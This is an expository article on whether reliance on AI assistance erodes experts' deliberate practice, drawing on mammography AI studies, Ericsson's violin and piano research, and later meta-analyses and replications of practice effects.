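# Reliance on AI assistance and the loss of deliberate practice in expert work

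## What expert skill is and how AI assistance enters expert work

Deliberate practice is effortful training aimed at specific weaknesses in a person's performance, with feedback on each attempt. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that experts in fields such as music, chess and medicine build their skill this way and need to keep practising this way to maintain it. AI assistance means using an AI system to make or advise on some of the judgements a professional would otherwise make. As these systems spread through medicine, software and accounting, researchers have begun to ask whether people who rely on them stop practising those judgements, and whether their skill then declines or, in beginners, never develops.

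For example, a radiologist reading screening mammograms opens the X-ray images of a woman without symptoms. Before the radiologist has searched them, software has already circled a patch of soft tissue and put a diamond on a cluster of calcifications, each with a score for how likely it is to be cancer. The radiologist will still examine both marked places, decide whether to call the woman back, and be responsible for that decision. But she may no longer practise searching an image with no marks on it and noticing a faint distortion on her own.

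In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI decision support. They were more accurate with the AI. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Reading time hardly changed, but the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and looked longer at the region that held the lesion (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4).

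Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search, and it was more efficient for finding cancer that day. The experiment could not show whether it was also poorer practice, because nobody tested the radiologists again after a year of daily use. The effect on practice may depend largely on when the AI marks appear. In this experiment, the readers activated them during the reading. According to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the work, the researchers are now comparing AI information that appears as soon as a case opens with information that appears on request. A radiologist who has to ask for the marks can search first and compare afterwards.

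### Expert performance, experience and reputation

To tell whether an expert has lost skill, we need to know how much she had, which is hard to establish in many professions. Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, reserved the term expert performance for superior performance that a person can reproduce on tasks that represent the work of the field. One brilliant diagnosis does not qualify because it may have been luck, and a high mark in an anatomy quiz does not qualify because answering quizzes is not part of a radiologist's work. Chess meets the standard easily because a master will almost always beat a recreational player. Screening mammography comes close because researchers can collect old images for which pathology or later follow-up settled the diagnosis, and count how many cancers each reader finds.

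Reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. Ericsson listed tasks on which peer-recognised experts sometimes did no better than novices, including picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. In a magazine article, he and his co-authors described a study of randomly assigned patients in which therapists with advanced degrees and decades of experience were not reliably more successful than novices with three months of training. In *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* (2008), Ericsson noted that early studies could not show that the general physicians their peers rated best were more accurate than undistinguished colleagues. Clients often have little besides an adviser's confidence to judge by, and the adviser is usually the person best able to explain away a bad result.

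Years on the job are not a much better guide. *Systematic review* (Choudhry and colleagues, 2005) collected 62 evaluations that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, performance declined with age or experience on every outcome, while in one it improved on every outcome. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered research from mid-2004 to 2020 and had more favorable results. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 linked more experience with better care on at least some measures, 22 showed no association and 14 linked it with worse care. Safety improved with experience, especially in surgery.

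These counts of findings do not measure how large the differences were, and a doctor's age can reflect things other than practice, such as how long ago she learned the current guidelines. The reviews show that, except in surgical safety, twenty years in the job is weak evidence of how well a doctor works now, but they do not show that experience harms anyone.

Harwell and Southwick (2021), who had both worked with Ericsson, add in *Beyond 10,000 Hours* that a person can have expertise, meaning knowledge and standing, without having reached or maintained expert performance. A specialist who relies on AI could therefore keep her title, her knowledge and her colleagues' respect while her performance slipped. Researchers can also confuse expertise with performance. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of eye-tracking research in which six of the eight radiology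 studies had classed people as experts solely by level of training or years of experience. Any study of skill loss that recruits its experts this way starts with people whose skill may already vary a good deal.

### Learned skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. It defines a skill as a learned behaviour, supported by relevant knowledge, that a person uses to accomplish a task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that many skills draw on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. Public worry about AI often confuses the two, for example by treating a radiologist's ability to read a mammogram as the same thing as her general ability to think.

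Cash and colleagues expect AI to threaten skills more than abilities, though their reason is indirect. When researchers try to improve basic abilities through training, people mostly get better at the task they trained on. Any wider change is small and seems to come from using existing mental resources more efficiently, not from increasing them. If deliberate training barely changes these abilities, relying on AI may not change them much either.

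The inference has a gap, because an ability can be hard to improve but easy to weaken. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what handing work to AI might do over decades or in early childhood. For a professional who trained before adopting the software, the more likely risk is to the specific skill she hands over. A radiologist who lets software search images for her may get worse at searching, but she has no particular reason to expect her memory to decline.

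### Performance and learning

Improvement during training can be a misleading sign of learning, though teachers and managers tend to judge training by it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that show this. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that let a person retain a skill and apply it in new situations. Either can happen without the other. For example, a newcomer who rides the bus to work learns the route, but nobody can observe this until she has to drive.

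More troublingly, performance during practice and lasting skill can move in opposite directions. In a 1979 experiment by J. B. Shea and Morgan, people learned three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order. One group finished all 18 trials of one movement before starting the next, while the other did the same number of trials with the movements mixed unpredictably. The first group was faster throughout practice, but the second did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. A related pattern appeared among British postal workers learning to type postcodes. Those who trained in long daily sessions reached a given standard in fewer days, but those who trained in shorter sessions over more days retained the skill better.

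Learners often fail to notice this. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people judge how much they are learning by how well they perform during practice, and so may prefer conditions that teach them less.

None of these experiments involved AI. An important difference is that even the people on the easier schedule made every arm movement themselves, whereas a professional with an AI tool may skip part of the task. AI assistance resembles the easier schedule in that it visibly improves current work, while any effect on what the person could do alone stays hidden as long as the assistance continues. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist who studies software developers, told Scientific American for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that people can perform at a high level because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

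A study of AI and skill has to distinguish unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI, from assisted performance, which is how well the person and the AI do it together. In the experiment by Gommers and colleagues, unaided performance was 0.93 and assisted performance was 0.97, so the benefit of the AI at that time was 0.04. Loss of skill is the drop in a person's unaided performance since an earlier date, ideally compared with the change over the same period in similar people who never had the AI. Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so they are compared with beginners who trained without the AI. Assisted performance can rise for years while unaided performance falls, and a hospital that records results only with the AI switched on will miss the decline.

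Assisted performance is also not a simple sum of what the person and the machine can each do. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme judge 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The AI was wrong in nearly half the cases by design, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the unaided round always came first. Still, the fall in sensitivity is large, and it is not a loss of skill, because the same readers had found most of those cancers without help six weeks earlier.

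An unaided test can also underestimate skill. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which Air Force trainees practised tracking a moving target until fatigue held their scores down. Another test after a rest showed that they had kept learning. Similarly, a radiologist who reads scans badly on the day the software fails might be tired or unsettled by the change in routine, and might not have lost any skill.

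### Forms of AI assistance

How much practice an AI tool displaces depends on which part of a judgement it handles. Roughly speaking, a professional has to notice that something needs attention, work out what it is, decide what to do, do it, and check the result.

Alerts, such as marks on a mammogram or a warning that two drugs interact, take over some of the noticing. The professional still practises interpretation, but on things the software has flagged rather than ones she picked out herself. The absence of an alert also has an effect. According to RSNA, Gommers said that a low AI score probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

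When AI makes a recommendation, it also proposes the interpretation or decision, such as a probable diagnosis, a treatment, or the best move in a chess position. The person then accepts or rejects it. Judging an answer takes effort, but it is different from producing one, especially when the answer appears before the person has formed a view.

AI-written drafts are harder to classify. A tool that transcribes a consultation mostly saves typing, but one that writes the discharge summary also has to select what matters in the patient's record, which is part of clinical judgement. Much the same is true when a tool writes the first draft of a contract for a lawyer or the first version of a function for a programmer. The professional then edits the draft, and how much thinking she still does depends on how thoroughly she edits.

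The most extensive form of AI assistance is delegation to an agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task and chooses the steps itself. The person sets the goal and inspects the outcome, so she practices specifying and supervising but gets little practice at the work in between.

One chatbot can fill all these roles, so the product does not determine the form of assistance. Cash and colleagues give the example of a student with a mathematics problem, who might ask the AI for a suggestion about how to approach it, a solution with an explanation, or a solution to review, or might simply have the AI submit the answer. They expect each use to affect the student's skill differently. A busy doctor who accepts a recommendation without reading it is delegating in practice, whatever the vendor calls it. This is one way use turns into over-reliance, meaning use beyond what serves the user's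 aim.

### How many health workers use AI, and how many worry

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States in March 2026. At least once a week, 74% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses used generative AI at work, up from 38% and 46% a year earlier. 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling, the loss of professional skill through technology. The press widely reported the two deskilling figures in June. The sample was small and drawn from online panels, and the sponsor, Wolters Kluwer, sells information and software to both professions.

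The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, though not all of them answered every question. Its headline figure of 81% for awareness or use of AI combines the 72% who had brought at least one kind of AI tool into their practice with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. AI was used by 30% to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and by 17% to assist with diagnosis. These physicians were therefore more likely to use AI for the reading and writing that surrounds a diagnosis than for the diagnosis itself.

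The Association also asked physicians whose skills were in danger. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the top two levels of concern for medical students and residents, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Physicians with under ten years in practice were more worried about their own skills (35%) than those with over thirty (21%). Trainees may well be the most exposed, since they have the most left to learn. But a physician who thinks her own skill is safe is probably judging by her current performance with the software, which is the kind of evidence Soderstrom and Bjork found unreliable.

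## Ericsson's account of deliberate practice

If years on the job do not reliably make people better at it, something else must explain why a few become much better than the rest. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that differences between performers, even elite ones, come largely from how much deliberate practice they have done. The traditional explanation was talent. Francis Galton, a Victorian pioneer of the study of heredity, held that practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, until a person reaches a maximum fixed by nature. Ericsson and his colleagues rejected the fixed maximum and argued that most people stop improving far below what they could achieve. Height was one of the few inborn limits they accepted, though they thought heredity might also influence how much hard practice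 a person is willing and able to do.

### The conditions of deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues took their conditions for deliberate practice from laboratory research on learning and from the long history of schooling. The learner has to concentrate and try to improve. The task has to suit what she already knows, so that she understands it after brief instruction. She needs immediate, informative feedback, and she has to repeat the same task or similar ones. Under these conditions, people become faster and more accurate at mental, perceptual and physical tasks. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated learners barely improve.

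The harder a skill is, the more ways there are to do it wrong, and a learner may settle on a poor method without noticing. For complex skills, Ericsson and colleagues therefore added a teacher, who diagnoses each learner's errors, sets exercises to correct them and decides when the learner is ready for something harder. Lessons are expensive, so most of the practice takes place between them, when the learner works alone on what the teacher has set. For example, a violin teacher who hears a pupil go out of tune whenever her left hand moves up the neck might give her a week of slow exercises made up mostly of that movement.

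Deliberate practice takes effort, which limits how much of it anyone can do. In the training studies that Ericsson and colleagues reviewed, the benefit of extra practice shrank after two hours a day and more or less disappeared after four. Ericsson (2006) added in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* that elite performers in many fields practise for about an hour at a stretch and never consistently exceed five hours a day. Musicians and athletes told researchers that they lost concentration before they ran out of time. Nobody could therefore spend a whole working day on deliberate practice, but it is fair to ask whether a job leaves room for an hour or two.

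### Work, play and purposeful practice

Workers have to perform well right away. Mistakes cost money or cause harm, so workers stick to methods they trust instead of trying others that might turn out better. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of experienced software users, who tend to use a small set of commands and never learn the more efficient ones.

Work also rarely provides enough repetitions of the situations a person needs to practice. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, one or two of which test a particular weakness. In the same time with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred and keep returning to the kind he misses. Ericsson and colleagues claimed only that work is a poor setting for learning, not that people learn nothing from it. It is poorest when it becomes routine and the person does the job acceptably without trying to improve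 any part of it.

Play differs from practice in its aim. A violinist who runs through a favourite piece for pleasure may be hard to tell from one who is practising, but she is not trying to fix anything.

Ericsson later used the term purposeful practice for effortful practice that has a goal and feedback but no teacher to design it. For example, in his early memory research with the psychologist William Chase, volunteers practised recalling strings of digits. One volunteer only rehearsed the digits and hardly improved. Another worked out an efficient system for storing and retrieving them and raised his performance by more than 1,000%. Purposeful practice can work very well, but the learner has to find a good method herself.

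The difference between purposeful and deliberate practice can be small in daily life. A radiologist who reads old mammograms with known diagnoses and checks each answer is doing purposeful practice. If a senior colleague chose those cases because they show a type of cancer the radiologist keeps missing, the exercise comes close to deliberate practice.

### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson and colleagues tested their account on violinists at the Music Academy of West Berlin, because violinists' practice was easy to identify. The professors nominated 14 students who might have careers as international soloists, and 10 of these students took part. The researchers matched these "best" violinists by age and sex with 10 "good" violinists from the same department and with 10 students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. They called the music education students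 "the music teachers", after their most likely career.

The 30 students were 23 years old on average and had similar histories. They had taken up the violin at about eight and decided to become musicians at about 15. But the best violinists had done well in an average of 2.9 open competitions, compared with 0.6 for the good violinists and 0.2 for the music teachers.

In interviews, the students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since starting. They also rated 22 musical and everyday activities from 0 to 10 for effort, pleasure and relevance to improving on the violin. They then kept a diary for a week, accounting for every quarter of an hour and posting the sheets to the researchers each day.

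Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone their highest rating for relevance. The students rated its effort at 8.0, compared with 3.3 for playing alone for fun. The pleasure ratings fit the theory less well. Ericsson and colleagues claimed that deliberate practice is not inherently enjoyable, but the students rated practising alone at 7.2 for pleasure, slightly above the 6.5 average for all activities, though below the 8.3 they gave playing for fun.

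During the diary week, all three groups spent about 50 hours on music. The best and good violinists practised alone for 24.3 of those hours, and the music teachers for 9.3. The best and good violinists also slept more than the music teachers (60 hours compared with 54.6) and took more naps, which the researchers interpreted as recovery from the effort of practice.

The best violinists did not practise more than the good violinists that week, so current practice could not explain why they played better. But by the age of 18, the best violinists had accumulated an estimated 7,410 hours of solitary practice, compared with 5,301 for the good violinists and 3,420 for the music teachers. Ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras had accumulated 7,336 hours by the same age, nearly as many as the best students. To catch up, a good violinist would have had to practise five extra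 hours a week for more than eight years, on top of a schedule already close to the most a person can sustain.

These totals depend on the students' memory. The researchers could check the estimates only for current practice, and those were about five hours a week higher than the students' diaries showed. The students seem to have reported how much they aimed to practise. The overestimate was similar in all three groups, and students who gave higher estimates generally did practise more, so the ranking may well be right even if the totals are too high. The estimates also covered all the time students practised by themselves, whether or not they were working on what the teacher had set.

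The larger problem is that quick improvement may lead to more practice, because children who improve quickly may get more encouragement and better teachers. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test whether talent leads to practice. They thought it unlikely, because few people would keep up such demanding work unless it improved their playing. But a child who improves faster has more reason to keep it up, so this reply does not settle the matter. Researchers have since disputed, in replications and meta-analyses, how much of the difference practice explains.

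### The pianists

The second study compared groups that were much further apart in skill and measured their playing directly. It included 12 expert pianists, who were advanced students at a Berlin music academy, and 12 amateurs of about the same age. The experts had started at 5.8 years old on average and the amateurs at 9.9. In the diary week, the experts practised alone for 26.7 hours and the amateurs for 1.9. By the age of 18, the experts had accumulated an estimated 7,606 hours of practice and the amateurs 1,606.

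Ericsson and colleagues gave both groups two general tests of speed, matching symbols to digits and pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. The experts did no better than the amateurs on either test, but they were faster on every task that resembled piano playing, and their lead grew when the two hands had to make different movements at once. Each pianist also played a short Bach prelude three times, trying to repeat the same interpretation. The experts reproduced their pattern of loud and soft more consistently, with an average correlation between performances of 0.87, against 0.70 for the amateurs.

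Pianists' total hours of practice predicted their speed on these tasks about as well as whether they were experts. For the hardest two-handed task, accumulated practice alone explained 73% of the variance in speed between individuals. But that figure comes from comparing near-professionals with people who practised for two hours a week. Among musicians of similar standing, there is much less variation for practice to explain. The results on the general tests may matter more here, because they suggest that the experts' advantage came from specific learned skills rather than generally faster reactions.

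### The 10,000-hour rule

Ericsson reported that the best violinists in the Berlin study had practised for more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, about 2,500 more than the good violinists and 5,000 more than the music teachers. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the 10,000-hour figure famous in his book *Outliers* (2008) as the amount of practice it takes to become an expert.

The study does not support such a rule. The figure was an average for ten people, so some of them had practised less. At 20 they were very promising students but still a long way from their peak. According to Ericsson, elite musicians need closer to 20 or 30 years of training and often peak between the ages of 30 and 40. The figure also included only hours of solitary practice. All three groups spent much of their week on music, so counting all those hours would not have shown the difference between them.

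The amount of practice needed also varies by field. People who train their memory for competitions have reached world level in under two years, and some very tall basketball players have reached the highest professional ranks in about six. The 10,000-hour rule was preceded by a ten-year rule, which came from research on chess masters, and Ericsson wrote that the number ten was not magical either. He said much the same about 10,000 hours in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Achieving Peak Performance*, stressing that even the most talented people had spent a tremendous amount of time practising alone.

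### Why most people stop improving

Ericsson's explanation begins with how people learn everyday skills such as driving. At first, a beginner has to think about what the task requires and try to avoid gross mistakes. With experience, she makes fewer obvious mistakes, performs more smoothly and needs to concentrate less. People reach an acceptable level in most everyday skills in less than 50 hours. After that the skill becomes automatic, so she can perform it with little effort but loses much of her control over how she does it. Most people, for instance, would struggle to describe how they tie their shoelaces.

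Automaticity frees attention for other things, but it also stops improvement, because people cannot easily adjust what they no longer notice themselves doing. Further experience then mostly strengthens their existing habits. Ericsson called this arrested development, and he thought it described most professionals, who reach an average level within a few years and stay there for the rest of their careers.

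Experienced workers can rise above the plateau, so it is not the natural limit Galton thought it was. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of typesetters with around ten years of experience, whose performance rose by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced bonuses for higher performance. Some of that gain may have come from working harder rather than from greater skill, but ten years of daily work had not brought them to their maximum.

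Expert performers keep improving because they resist automaticity. They look for tasks that they cannot yet do reliably but could master within hours of concentrated practice. For example, a typist who wants to get faster pushes herself to type 10 to 20% above her normal speed, which most people can keep up for only 15 to 30 minutes a day. At that speed she stumbles over particular combinations of keys and learns which ones slow her down. She practises those combinations separately, then works them back into ordinary text. Her normal speed rises, and she can start again from the new level.

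People do not naturally choose such tasks. The researchers Janice Deakin and Stephen Cobley observed figure skaters and found that the skaters spent much of their limited practice time on jumps they had already mastered. More skilled skaters spent more of their practice time on jumps and other challenging elements. Part of a coach's value may be in making people practise what they are bad at.

Ericsson noted that even some experts eventually stop pursuing excellence and let their skill become automatic. They may keep performing well for some time, but they no longer do the practice that made them better.

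### Mental representations

According to Ericsson, this practice mainly improves the expert's mental representations, the organised knowledge she uses to perceive a situation, plan what to do and notice errors. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. They quickly formed an impression of the position, which brought a few promising moves to mind, and then worked out where each move would lead. Later researchers found that, after a brief look at a position, strong players can recall it far better than weak players can. This advantage almost disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so it comes from knowledge of chess rather than a better general memory.

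Skilled typists have a similar advantage. They read ahead of the word they are typing and start moving their fingers towards later keys. When experimenters hid the upcoming text, the experts could no longer prepare these movements and slowed to nearly the speed of less skilled typists.

Experts use the same representations to correct themselves. Serious chess players may spend up to four hours a day studying published games between masters. The player covers the next move, works out what she would play and compares her choice with the master's. If they differ, she has probably overlooked something, and she analyses the position until she finds out what it was. She can then correct that fault without disturbing the rest of her game. The more detailed her plan was, the more precisely she can locate the mistake, whereas if she had merely guessed, she would learn little more than that she was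 wrong.

This also explains how an expert gradually needs her teacher less. As a musician's idea of how a passage should sound becomes more exact, she can hear for herself where her playing departs from it, and so supplies part of the feedback that once came from her teacher. It seems to follow that someone whose representations weakened would perform worse and be less able to notice it.

In chess, at least, this kind of study seems to matter more than competition. Ericsson reports research by Neil Charness and colleagues in which time spent studying alone was the best predictor of a player's skill, and the number of tournament games added very little to the prediction once study time was accounted for. Practice also seems to help people handle events that rarely come up at work. Pilots who had rehearsed a particular emergency in a simulator handled it better when it happened in the air.

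### Keeping a skill

The worry about AI and experienced professionals also assumes that people must keep practising to retain their skill. Ericsson's writings are less definite on this than on how people acquire skill. In 1993, he and his colleagues noted that moderate skill in typing or a foreign language fades slowly, and that people quickly regain it. They assumed that active young experts need a negligible amount of practice to stay at their level. In 2006, Ericsson put more weight on maintaining skill. He wrote that athletes and musicians who cut back their practice perform worse, and that they appear to need continued challenge and strain to preserve what they have gained.

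The two positions are compatible, because the young experts in the 1993 study were practising hard anyway to improve. But they leave open how much practice an ordinary professional needs, which probably varies greatly between skills. Swimmers who stop training lose about half of their muscles' respiratory capacity within a week, but a man who had trained himself as an adult to name musical notes by ear could still do so almost as well 13 years later, apparently without deliberately maintaining the skill.

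In *Maintaining excellence*, Krampe (1994) compared 48 pianists in four groups of 12: young experts, young amateurs, older experts and older amateurs. The young pianists were about 25 on average and the older ones about 60. All took general tests of speed, performed a range of tasks at the keyboard and estimated how much they had practised at each stage of life.

The older pianists were slower than the young ones on the general tests, and expertise made no difference. At the keyboard, the older amateurs were still slower than the young amateurs, but the older experts generally performed at the level of the young experts. The older experts practiced about 40% as much each week as the young experts, or roughly eleven hours if the young experts averaged the 26.7 hours reported in 1993. Krampe and Ericsson (1996), in an article also called *Maintaining excellence*, reported that the older experts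 performed slightly below the young ones.

Differences in skill among the older experts were most closely related to how much they had practised in the last ten years. If their early training had lasted them a lifetime, the best predictor should have been how much they practised when young. Their advantage also did not extend to the general tests, although it should have if they had simply been born with quick hands and minds. Krampe concluded that they were keeping up particular skills by continuing to practise them.

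The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The psychologist David Hambrick, who later became a prominent critic of Ericsson's theory, noted in a 1998 summary of the article that the practice estimates added little to what age and expertise already explained. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because pianists whose fingers held up well had more reason to keep practising. All the pianists in the analysis could still play the Bach prelude, so the study offers little guidance about people who have given up altogether.

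Practice also seems to have protected only skills that demanded speed, where the age differences appeared. Krampe found no decline with age when the pianists memorised sequences of notes or controlled the tempo and loudness of the Bach prelude, even among amateurs who practised little. Professional judgement may resemble these slower tasks more than rapid finger movements, so it might need less practice to maintain than an expert pianist's technique. The study tested only pianists, so it cannot show whether this is true.

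More recent research confirms that skill can last but doesn't show what preserves it. In *No Perceptual Discrimination Between Healthy Musicians' Early and Late Recordings*, Düvel, Trzciński and Kopiez (2025) used six pairs of recordings, each of one professional musician playing the same piece by the age of 40 and again at 65 or later. When 200 listeners judged whether each recording came from a younger or an older musician, they did no better than chance. Düvel and colleagues suggest that the musicians had compensated for the effects of age. But the study included only five musicians, all of whom had aged in good health and were still making records, and it did not measure how much they practised.

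### A checklist for any work arrangement

Ericsson's conditions provide a benchmark for judging whether a way of working gives people practice, with or without AI. It makes most sense to apply them to one skill at a time, because a job may exercise some skills and neglect others. An arrangement that lacks only the teacher still offers purposeful practice. The six conditions, with a radiologist as the example, are:

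1. A defined goal. She is trying to improve a specific part of her performance, such as noticing faint distortions in dense tissue, as well as getting through the day's cases.
2. Difficulty just beyond her current ability. She cannot yet do the task reliably, but she could learn to with a few hours of concentrated practice.
3. Her own effort. She searches the image and commits herself to an answer before she sees anyone else's.
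4. Immediate feedback. She learns soon afterwards whether she was right and, if not, what she missed.
5. Repetition with correction. She meets similar cases while she still remembers the mistake, and can try to do better.
6. A teacher's design. Someone who knows both the field and her weaknesses chooses the cases and decides when to make them harder.

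## How much of expert performance practice explains

Ericsson's conditions are a useful benchmark only if practice matters roughly as much as he thought. Psychologists have argued about this since his 1993 article, and they have often confused three claims. The first is that nobody becomes an expert without a great deal of practice. The second is that any healthy person who practises enough will become an expert. The third, and most disputed, is that practice accounts for most of the differences in performance between people, so the better of two performers is usually the one who has practised more.

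In 1993 Ericsson and his colleagues argued that deliberate practice is necessary for expert performance and that it explains differences in performance between people. They came close to claiming that it is also sufficient, since they thought their theory could explain why exceptional performance is rare without assuming that talent is scarce.

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that practice can improve everyone's performance without explaining why some people perform better than others. Suppose one pianist reaches a certain level after 2,000 hours of practice and stops, while a slower learner needs 6,000 hours to reach the same level. Both improved with practice, but the difference in their hours does not correspond to a difference in skill.

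### Necessary but not sufficient

Psychologists on both sides accept that practice is necessary. Even critics such as Hambrick and his co-authors call it uncontroversial that expertise takes training and that training can produce massive gains, as in Ericsson's own research on memory for digits. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, also list the need for extended practice among the points both camps accept.

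In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, Gobet describes a survey of 104 Argentinian chess players that he and Guillermo Campitelli published in 2007. Players who became masters had practised for an average of 11,053 hours before reaching that level. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players with more than 25,000 hours never became masters.

Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of these totals include years in which a player mostly played socially and seldom studied. That may well explain part of the spread, which is just as wide for hours of solitary study (1,612 to 14,196). Still, even the player who became a master fastest had practiced for thousands of hours, and the players who never became masters had practiced far more.

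Ability seems to explain some of the differences in performance that practice does not. In an experiment that Hambrick and colleagues describe, people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece, and general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast they learned. Among 10,088 military personnel in 31 jobs, the correlation between an ability test and hands-on performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 between the first and second year of experience, then levelled off. This only partly supports Ericsson's expectation that general ability would matter less once people had acquired the specialised skills of their field.

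### Differences between people

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) was the first meta-analysis of how well practice predicts performance across all the main fields in which researchers had studied it. The researchers searched more than 9,000 articles and selected 88 studies that had estimated each person's accumulated practice and measured their performance. They pooled 157 correlations from these studies, which covered 11,135 people. They counted any structured activity done specifically to improve performance as deliberate practice, even if no teacher had designed it.

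The results are shares of variance, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The share that practice explains is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so with a correlation of 0.5, practice explains 25% of the variance. "Explains" is a statistical term here and does not imply that practice caused the differences.

Across all fields, practice explained 12% of the variance. The three researchers later revised their figures in a *Corrigendum* (2018), which raised the overall share to 14%. The revised shares for each field were:

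| Field | Number of correlations | Number of people | Variance explained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | 1% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks against applying Ericsson's ideas to doctors or accountants. The 321 people were computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, and none of the seven correlations involved solitary practice. According to Ericsson and Harwell, the researchers who studied the referees remarked that most of the practice they had counted was irrelevant to making accurate calls. Among the insurance sellers, the number of cases a person handled predicted sales performance better (a correlation of 0.37) than current or accumulated deliberate practice did (0.21 and 0.13). The sellers may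 have learned more from ordinary work than from practice, but successful sellers may also attract more cases.

Macnamara et al. suggest that the figures for education and the professions are low because deliberate practice is harder to define there, and because people may have started with different amounts of knowledge, so that some needed less practice than others. Practice also explained 24% of the variance in performance in predictable activities such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency, and much professional work is closer to the unpredictable kind.

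The result also depended on how practice was measured. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5% in studies that used diaries or other ongoing records. Macnamara et al. consider the records more accurate and suspect that the true relationship is weaker than their average suggests. However, as Ericsson and Harwell note, nobody has kept such records on aspiring experts throughout their development, so the records leave out most of the practice that the theory is about.

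At the highest levels, the relationship between practice and performance may reverse. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and leading chess players. Among young people and performers below the elite, those with more practice in their discipline generally performed better. But world-class adults had practised their discipline less than the people just below them. They had also practised other disciplines more when young, and their early progress had been more gradual.

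Someone who reaches international level with less practice than her rivals probably has some other advantage, such as ability or a better choice of discipline. If researchers compare only people who reached that level, less practice can look like a benefit even if the extra practice did not hold the others back.

### The violin study repeated

*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* describes how Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the Berlin violin study in Cleveland. Over more than four years, they recruited 39 students, 13 in each of three groups. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music nominated the best and the good violinists. The less accomplished violinists came from the music department of a neighbouring university, which had lower admission standards. The students estimated their past practice the same way as in Berlin.

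The main change was a double-blind procedure. The Berlin researchers had apparently told the students the purpose of the study, and nothing in their article suggests that the interviewers were unaware of each student's group. An interviewer who expects the best violinists to report the most practice can influence their answers without meaning to. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know each student's group, and the students did not know the purpose of the study or that there were different groups. Macnamara and Maitra also registered their hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data.

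By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an estimated average of 8,224 hours, the good violinists for 9,844 and the less accomplished for 4,558. In both cities the weakest group had practised least, but only in Berlin had the best violinists practised more than the good ones. The good violinists' higher average could easily be due to chance, since individual totals in that group ranged from 3,120 to 21,268 hours.

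In the Cleveland study, practice explained 26% of the variance in performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 44%. Macnamara and Maitra give a figure of 48% for the Berlin study. The two percentages are not quite comparable because the Berlin figure comes from an analysis that combined the best and good violinists into one group, while the Cleveland analysis kept all three groups separate.

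With 13 students in a group, the replication is too small to show that the best violinists never practise more than the good ones. The Cleveland students had also successfully entered 8.4 competitions on average, compared with 1.2 in Berlin, so they may have been more accomplished overall, and practice may distinguish people less at higher levels. But the Berlin result was uncertain too. In 2014 Ericsson published a confidence interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best Berlin violinists' average practice, which includes the good violinists' average of 5,301.

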